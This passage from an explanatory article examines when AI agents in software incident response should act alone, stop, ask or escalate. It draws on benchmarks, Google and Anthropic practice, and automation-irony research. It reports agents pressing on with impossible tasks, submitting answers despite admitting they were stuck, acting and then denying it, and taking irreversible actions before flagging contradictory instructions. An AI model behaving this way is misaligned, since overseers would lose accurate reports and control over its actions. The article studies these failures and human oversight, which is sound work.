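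Suppose a shop loses 120 minutes for each wrong answer it acts on and 12 minutes for each case it leaves to a person. If it acted on every answer, it would lose about 56 minutes per case with Luna and 90 with Haiku. It would lose only 12 minutes per case by leaving them all to a person, so an agent that is right 21 per cent of the time should not act alone on either model.

Most of the cases Luna gave up on had few or no traces, including all five from a dataset with none. mABC needs traces to follow the calls between services, but the other data contained enough evidence to find the right component. On those five cases, agents that wrote their own database queries found it in 95.6 per cent of attempts, and Codex in 96.7 per cent. "Undetermined" described the limits of mABC's method, and an engineer who took it to mean that the data contained no answer would have stopped investigating too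 soon.

### Tests of stopping and asking

Agents often continue with a task they cannot complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing every tool that all the successful runs had used. They told the models to first judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if a required tool was missing. GPT-5.5 still attempted 23.5 per cent of the 1,036 impossible tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B attempted 73.9 per cent. Failed attempts used two to five times as much text as stopping early.

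Some of these attempts produced the expected answer anyway. In 91 of the 100 that the researchers read, the model had answered without calling any required tool, possibly because it had memorised the public test. A model can't have memorised the answer to a live incident, so these rates may not carry over to operations.

Separating planning from execution greatly reduced how often Qwen3.5-122B continued with impossible tasks. Alone, it continued with 57.8 per cent of them. When it planned and a second model carried out the plan, the figure fell to between 2.6 and 4.1 per cent. The planner has to list the necessary capabilities before either model calls a tool, which reveals missing ones early. But the measure counts only impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would get a perfect score.

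The paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* avoid that problem. Liu and colleagues found that models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done, but correctly held back from only about 60 per cent of the others. They did worst on conflicting evidence, such as a document dated 2024 in one record and 2025 in another. Models passed only 28 per cent of those pairs, less than half their rate for missing tools.

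This suggests that agents recognise when they cannot do something more readily than when they are unsure what something is. In the categories where the obstacle appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent the obstacle.

Higher stakes didn't make agents more careful. They held back correctly in 58.5 per cent of tasks that would change something and 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models did not raise their threshold in the escalation rule when *H* was larger, so the harness should set it for them.

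In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for missing facts. They hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent discovers the gaps as it works and can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the missing facts. The table shows the database results, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

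| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On the programming tasks, even the best model solved only about a tenth when it had to ask for missing facts. The test is strict, since one missed fact fails a task, but the models clearly had the skill to solve most of these tasks and a way to get the facts.

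The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude more often recognised the problem but didn't act on it. In 45 per cent of the failures the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A harness could look for such admissions and stop the submission.

### Escalating everything

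An agent that passes every alert to the on-call engineer never takes a wrong action, but it saves no one any work. If the shop's agent is right 97 per cent of the time, acting alone loses an average of 3.6 minutes per incident, while asking loses 12. Constant requests also tire the people who answer them. If a tired engineer's chance of deciding correctly falls to 90 per cent, the daytime threshold for acting alone drops to 80 per cent.

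Trinh and colleagues therefore measure how many missing facts an agent asks about (recall) and how many of its questions are relevant (precision). They combine the two in one score:

`Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

An agent that finds four out of five missing facts by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 8 per cent. The harmonic mean of the two is only 14.5 per cent, because a high value on one measure can't make up for a very low one on the other.

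Training can improve this judgement. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. They added a final reward for the share of missing facts the model had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which facts database tasks tend to leave out.

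Operations teams would also need to consider how disruptive an interruption is. A vague question that wastes a minute in the afternoon wakes someone up if the agent asks it at night. The agent can save minor doubts for the morning and call immediately only when a decision would shorten the outage or prevent damage.

### What to hand over

A person who takes over an incident needs to know what the agent saw, which explanations it ruled out, what it did, what is missing, and what decision it needs. In the night version of the shop's incident, the agent has found the new order format but doesn't know whether version 2.30 can read it. It could send this:

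| Part | Message at 02:27 |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Payments have failed since 02:19. Connections in use began rising just after release 2.31 at 02:02 and reached the limit of 50 at 02:19. Queries attached. |
| Explanations ruled out | The banner released at 02:15, because connections began rising 13 minutes earlier. |
| Actions taken | None. I have only read data. |
| What is missing | Whether 2.30 can read orders saved by 2.31. I found no test of this. |
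| Decision required | May I restart the payment service now? This should restore payments for about 17 minutes while the payments team decides whether a rollback is safe. |

The engineer can answer the last question without repeating the investigation. If the agent wrote only "Payments are down, please advise", the engineer would have to start from the beginning.

The attached queries let the engineer check the evidence for each claim, which is safer than relying on the agent's stated confidence. They are also useful for rechecking explanations the agent ruled out, because an empty search result may come from a broken log.

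The harness should fill in the list of actions from its own records, since some agents in *AgentAbstain* acted and then claimed they hadn't. During an outage, an engineer who believed such a claim might look elsewhere for the cause of a change the agent had made.

The agent should also explain any gaps in its findings. If mABC had reported that it couldn't follow the calls because there were no traces, an engineer would have known to try the metrics. Roig found that models tend to replace something missing with a plausible substitute, which can hide the gap. For example, a request about a service that doesn't exist might produce a confident report about one with a similar name.

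Palcuie has Claude leave to-dos in draft postmortems, which keeps unchecked guesses out of the records Claude later reads to summarise past incidents. He considers Claude's ability to notice its own uncertainty useful but imperfect. The method can only flag a guess when Claude has doubts about it, and Claude showed none when it repeatedly mistook the lost cache for a capacity problem.

Palcuie also uses Claude when his London team hands over to colleagues on the American West Coast at six in the evening. Claude condenses the day's 200 or 400 messages into a paragraph with links to the original discussions. He tells it to stick to summarising, and calls this probably the most uncomplicated benefit a team can get from a model. The handover depends on the person on call writing each debugging step in a shared channel, because Claude can't pass on a check that nobody recorded.

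## Whether people must stay in the loop

When Palcuie's team hands over at six in the evening, a colleague on the West Coast takes on the incident. Whether companies will keep needing that colleague depends on what the person does, and "human in the loop" can refer to several jobs. In the strict sense, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. In looser use, the phrase also covers people who monitor the agent, respond when it asks for help, decide what it may access or change, or are accountable for the damage it causes.

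| Role | At the web shop | When the person has to be available |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An engineer agrees to the rollback at 14:28 | Before every change |
| Supervising | Someone follows the agent's work and can stop it | Throughout the incident |
| Being on call for escalations | The agent wakes an engineer because it can't tell whether 2.30 reads the new orders | Only when the agent asks |
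| Setting permissions | The owners decide that the agent may restart one copy of a service | Beforehand |
| Answering for the result | The head of engineering explains the lost orders to customers | Afterwards |

A company can stop approving each of an agent's actions and still keep people in every other role. If the shop's agent restarts a service at 02:26 without asking, nobody is in the loop in the strict sense. But a person gave the agent permission to do this, it will call an engineer if the restart fails, and someone at the shop will have to explain any harm.

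Being accountable for the result is probably the hardest role to automate, because customers and regulators will want to hold a person or a company responsible. Research on this is thin even in medicine. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do. It found no empirical study of accountability or redress after an AI error.

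### Levels of autonomy

In his QCon talk, Palcuie adapted a scale that the car industry published in 2014 for self-driving vehicles. His levels depend on who detects a problem, who responds first, who prevents a repeat, and whether the system can handle any service or only one that its owners have carefully prepared. At level 1, software helps people detect problems. At level 2, which he says most mature systems have reached, alerts fire reliably by themselves, but people carry out every mitigation and write every fix. At level 3, people and AI respond together. At level 4, people take no part in the response. At level 5, an agent could join any team and work out that team's systems alone, which Palcuie equates with artificial general intelligence.

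He puts current practice at level 3. People often ask him whether Claude now fixes Anthropic's incidents, and he says no. As evidence, he points out that his team is hiring in London, Dublin and the United States, which it might not need to do if a model could handle on-call work. This evidence is indirect because companies hire for many reasons, but Anthropic still wants more on-call engineers even though it has unlimited use of its own models and employs the people who train them.

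Level 3 means something different on Google's scale. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, people do everything by hand at L0, and at L1 software investigates but people decide and act. At L2 the agent carries out a plan once a person has approved it. At L3 it acts alone in specific, well-defined cases, and at L4 it also handles complex incidents that no simple playbook covers. AI Operator already handles minor incidents at L3, so for those incidents Google has gone somewhat beyond what Palcuie describes.

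The level can also change during an incident. If AI Operator requests permission to act alone while the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones, or withdraws L3 rights across the company. Google therefore no longer requires a person to approve actions in minor incidents, but a supervisor can still step in.

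On 2 December, Stevens (2026) reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that the company NeuBird had given its agent the job of incident commander, the person who coordinates a response. The agent brings people in when it needs their judgment. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said that it can build a security patch and roll it out "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. No person can read and approve a patch in that time, so either the approval is an automatic check or the patch waits for someone. Ramakrishnan was describing a product on sale, in an interview at a trade event, so his claim is weak evidence that customers have changed how they work.

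### How much to hand over

Junghun Kim of Krafton wants every critical action left to people for now, though TechTarget quotes him as hoping to reach autonomy "someday". Beth Adele Long is stricter and favours giving agents read-only access in every case.

The best argument for keeping people in the loop may be that a company can gain a good deal without letting an agent change anything. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident reduced the average time to mitigation by 10 per cent, and people still made every decision. Krafton's much larger improvement also came while its AI tools only assisted. Beyond this, an agent acting alone could save only the time between a diagnosis and a person's response, and it would put the system at risk to do so.

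At night, that time can be most of the outage, as it was at the shop. Palcuie calls on-call work "a tax we levy on humans" and describes engineers who are paged at 3:00 and again at 4:30, then have to look presentable at a 9:00 meeting. He says that if agents handled the obvious rollbacks, people could spend their time preventing whole classes of incident.

People who want agents to act alone on bounded, reversible cases can also argue that a sleepy engineer is a poor safeguard. At Google, before an agent or a person takes a group of servers out of service, ordinary code in the gateway checks that the other servers have enough capacity. Calculating this is more dependable than having an engineer glance at a dashboard at three in the morning.

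Few public results support this position, however. Komodor's figure of about 30 per cent of cases solved without human help is a vendor's claim. According to TechTarget, these cases include rollbacks, restarts and changes of scale, and Komodor validated its models' accuracy before letting them act, but the article doesn't include the validation results. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how many it resolved without approval or how often it made matters worse.

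Palcuie adds an "asterisk" about timelines to his "no", because he thinks many people wouldn't be surprised if a model could do the job one day. He ended his talk with a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, which shows that length rising exponentially. The chart is based on tasks that a model completes half the time, and that success rate would be far too low for an agent that replaced the engineer on call. But if the trend continues, the gap between what models can do and what the job requires will shrink.

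The systems may also become more complex. Palcuie quotes a 2023 prediction by an OpenAI researcher known as roon that cheaper software will lead to so much more of it that growing complexity cancels every improvement in the tools. Google is preparing for up to four times as many code changes. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk published in May 2026, Reed says that AI's main effect on his work as an incident manager has been more incidents, because engineers now generate more code. Palcuie hopes that agents will also use computing power to simplify systems, though he calls that "a big if".

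This third position is a forecast, so it doesn't conflict with Kim's caution about today's agents. It is also about what models can do, and some limits on an operations agent have causes other than the model's abilities.

### What a stronger model would change

Even with a model that never drew a wrong conclusion from its evidence, the shop's agent would be right about the failing disk or the noisy neighbour only 60 per cent of the time if its only evidence was the database's latency. A better model could speed up the engineering by proposing or writing the missing counter, but it couldn't recover a trace that nobody kept.

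The new model would also lack the information that the standby database has never taken over. It might request this information, but it would get an answer only if somebody had written one down.

The new model would help most with unfamiliar failures. It would rule out a memory shortage as the reason a program reaches its database and then fails to connect. But the shop's owners would learn of the improvement only by testing the model on failures that are new to it, and such tests are small. *SREGym*, for example, has thirteen problems that were new to benchmarks.

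If the system refuses an agent's rollback, it would also refuse a better model using the same account, because it checks which account made the request and what that account may do. Google intends this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that however fast models evolve, their power to change production will stay within fixed limits that people control. Google also gives agents their own identities so that they can't perform actions reserved for people.

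What a stronger model does give the owners is a reason to reconsider, and they can work out how much evidence they need. By the earlier estimate, the shop gains from letting the agent roll back alone at night if fewer than 5.9 per cent of its rollbacks would be harmful, and by day if fewer than 0.8 per cent would. If the true share of harmful rollbacks is *h*, the chance of seeing *n* harmless ones in a row is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. To keep the risk of being fooled by luck below 5 per cent, the owners need

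`n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)`

That comes to 50 harmless rollbacks in a row to justify the night permission and 373 to justify the day permission. A team that rolls back once a week, with an engineer approving each rollback, would need about a year for the night permission and seven years for the day permission.

Google shortens the wait by replaying past incidents. Every night it tests its agents on recent ones, and it most trusts the answers that human experts have verified. An answer of "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the exact program and version. An agent moves from L2 to L3 only for particular kinds of incident, and only after sustained success on such data. Replays can't include a type of incident that has never happened, which is one reason Google leaves novel situations to people at L3.

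The old model also did all fifty of the good rollbacks. When the shop installs the stronger model, the owners may reasonably expect it to do better, but they will have less evidence about it than they had about the old one.

### How many errors an approval stops

Until the evidence is there, most companies rely on a person's approval. Suppose the agent's proposals are right with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still pass is

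`(1 − p) × (1 − c)`

With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the share of proposals that are wrong and still go ahead is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Out of a hundred proposals, twenty are wrong, and the reviewer stops ten of them. If the reviewer approves all eighty good proposals, the agent carries out ninety actions, and one in nine is a mistake.

| Proposals that are right | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong proposals approved, per 100 |
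|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 90% | 2 |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0% | 10 |

In the last row, the agent makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but the reviewer has got used to it being right and has stopped checking its work. The same number of mistakes gets through, so the better model hasn't made the shop any safer, and the review step still causes a delay.

Some reviewers may already be close to that row. @IT reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. If only 80 per cent of those requests were right, reviewers would be catching at most three of every 20 wrong ones. But many requests are harmless, so far more than 80 per cent may well be right, and the approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve carelessly.

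*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites reviews that link over-reliance on medical software to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of checking, all of which are present in an incident at night. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers to start rubber-stamping AI-written code if they have to read every line, and want them to review designs and policies instead. In the session that Salter edited, Long says that responders know from past experience how far to trust a colleague, while an AI tool is usually "often wrong, never in doubt" and produces a long block of text that takes more time to assess.

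Reed recounts an incident, which he heard about from others in his field, where the reviewers had almost no chance of catching an AI tool's mistake. A company was running the same service in Java and Go, and the Go version failed to tag some data. The responders knew little Go, so they asked the tool to translate the missing piece from Java. For the same reason, they struggled to review the result, and nobody had asked for tests. The new code caused a second incident. Reed thinks it made the whole affair two or three times as long, though he admits he can't prove it.

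The formula also assumes that reviewers judge a problem as well after seeing a proposal as they would have without one, but a wrong proposal may make their judgment worse.

### The experiment with nurses

Long said in her session that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it. She credited Reed, who had taken the point from AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). That article describes a hospital experiment that Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

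450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted the relevant data, and with both.

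Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100 per cent because it is measured as the gap between the average ratings of concern for emergencies and for other patients. For example, if a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average of 7 and other patients 3, the gap is 4 points. A 100 per cent drop reduces the gap to zero, so the nurse can't tell the groups apart. A 120 per cent drop makes it −0.8, which means the nurse worries more about the patients who are safe than about the emergencies.

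Adding the notes to a misleading prediction hardly helped, even when the notes contradicted it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo saying the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, "swept everything else away". Notes without a prediction had similar but weaker effects, both good and bad. Reed concludes that responders should use AI to gather evidence and direct their attention, but be wary of its recommendations. This would avoid some of the harm but lose some of the benefit.

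Long's summary is fair to the experiment, but it compares the best predictions with the worst. The average effect depends on how common each kind is. If every prediction produced either a gain of 60 per cent or a loss of 108 per cent, the AI would help on average as long as fewer than 36 per cent of predictions were misleading. There could still be a few disasters even if the average effect were positive. Also, most of the participants were students, and they were judging patients. An engineer can test an agent's claim with another query, which the participants could not do.

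Experience may partly protect reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, doctors read eye images alongside a mock AI system that was sometimes wrong. Trainees gave the correct answer 66.5 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 41.5 per cent when it was wrong. For experts the difference was too small to rule out chance. But the evidence is mixed, because according to the AI Frontiers article, years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. If the glaucoma result does carry over to operations, *c* depends on the reviewer's skill, and a company that automates its incident response has to work out how reviewers will gain that skill.

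### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers tended to see the human operator as unreliable and to automate as much as they could. The operator was left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something went wrong.

Plant operators lose the ability to take over if they seldom do it. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. A skilled operator who has only watched the controls for years may therefore have lost that skill by the time an alarm sounds. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving abnormally.

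Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving. Someone who steps in suddenly has to make decisions with very little information.

Having a person monitor the automation is not a reliable safeguard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She calls this "an impossible task". She also feared that the first people to monitor automated plants were "riding on their skills" from running plants manually, which their successors would not have.

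Part of her argument applies poorly to software. Nobody controls a payment service by hand, and alerts have long replaced people watching dials. AI Operator also gives engineers its whole investigation when it hands over, so they don't start without information. Her point about knowledge still applies well. An engineer can learn from a written investigation what the agent checked, but needs experience of the system to see what it failed to check.

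### The same worry in 2026

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that the average repair time will fall as agents take over routine incidents. He expects the repair time for complex incidents to "shoot up" because the people who respond to them will have lost touch with their systems.

Both could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a company has 90 routine incidents a year that take 30 minutes each, and 10 hard ones that take two hours each. An agent cuts the routine ones to 5 minutes, but the hard ones grow to four hours because the engineers are out of practice. The average still falls from 39 minutes to 28.5, so a report that gives only the average would show an improvement. To test Kalache's prediction, a company has to keep separate records of the incidents its agent hands over. Kalache offers no such data, and he works for Rootly,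 a company that helped build a training simulator for incidents.

Palcuie isn't selling a solution to the problem, and says he hasn't resolved it for himself. He asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works. He worries that senior engineers will lose their feel for the system and their motive to improve it. Small teams share on-call duty partly because people who are woken by an alarm will make sure its cause is fixed. He also worries that junior engineers will miss the easy incidents they used to learn from, and may misjudge the first big one that the model can't solve.

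One of Palcuie's own stories suggests the opposite. When programs began crashing in production, a teammate who had not yet trained for on-call work pointed Claude Code at the logs. Claude found the failing line before Palcuie had read two pages of them by hand. Agents evidently let newcomers contribute sooner. It's unclear from the story whether the teammate could have found the line without Claude, or would have known if Claude had picked the wrong one.

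Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to become architects who set limits for agents and check their work. This makes sense for skills that nobody will need again, but AI Operator hands an incident to a person whenever it can't find the cause, which is when manual skills matter most. Malesevic and Heiser, in Google's shorter account, require agents to have plans for AI failures and backup options, "automated or manual", and a manual backup needs people who have kept in practice.

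### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, train on a simulator. Software teams have their own forms of simulator practice. A 2020 blog post, also called *Ironies of automation* and written before the current agents, names chaos experiments, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system, and game days, on which a team rehearses an incident. Reed recommends both so that responders already have ways to gain time when they need them. Rootly's simulator puts an engineer in charge of a failing online shop while language models play the chief executive and customer support.

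These exercises are limited because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore thought that training should teach general strategies, and she cited research showing that practice in recognising known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones. A trainer can still choose a fault that is new to the trainee. For example, the shop could rehearse the retry storm from *SREGym*, which few engineers will have seen.

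The evidence that drills help in software operations is weak. Kalache relies on aviation, where captains in the United States train or take a test every six months. He also describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misread an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airlines already rehearsed engine failures, so rehearsal doesn't guarantee that a crew will respond correctly. When Dropbox told him that graduates of his software school were too inexperienced at troubleshooting, he gave students broken systems to repair, but he doesn't report whether later graduates did better. Neither Kalache nor Reed cites a trial. Researchers could run one by giving half of a company's on-call engineers monthly drills and comparing both halves on a simulated incident unlike any in the drills.

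Rotating manual work would give engineers practice on real incidents. In one daytime incident out of five, the shop's agent could investigate as usual but hold back its answer until the engineer has written down a diagnosis or ten minutes have passed. The engineer would then form an opinion before the agent's answer could sway it. Over a year, comparing the engineers' diagnoses with the agent's would also give the owners an estimate of *p* and show which mistakes their engineers share with the agent. The agent should not hold back its answer while a fault is destroying data.

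False proposals meant to keep reviewers alert belong in drills, not among real proposals. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. In a drill, everyone expects some false proposals, and the owners can count how many the reviewers catch.

Practice also becomes more important as the agent improves. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. If the shop's agent resolves 95 of its 100 incidents a year and five engineers share the other five, each engineer handles only one real incident a year, after the agent has failed to solve it.
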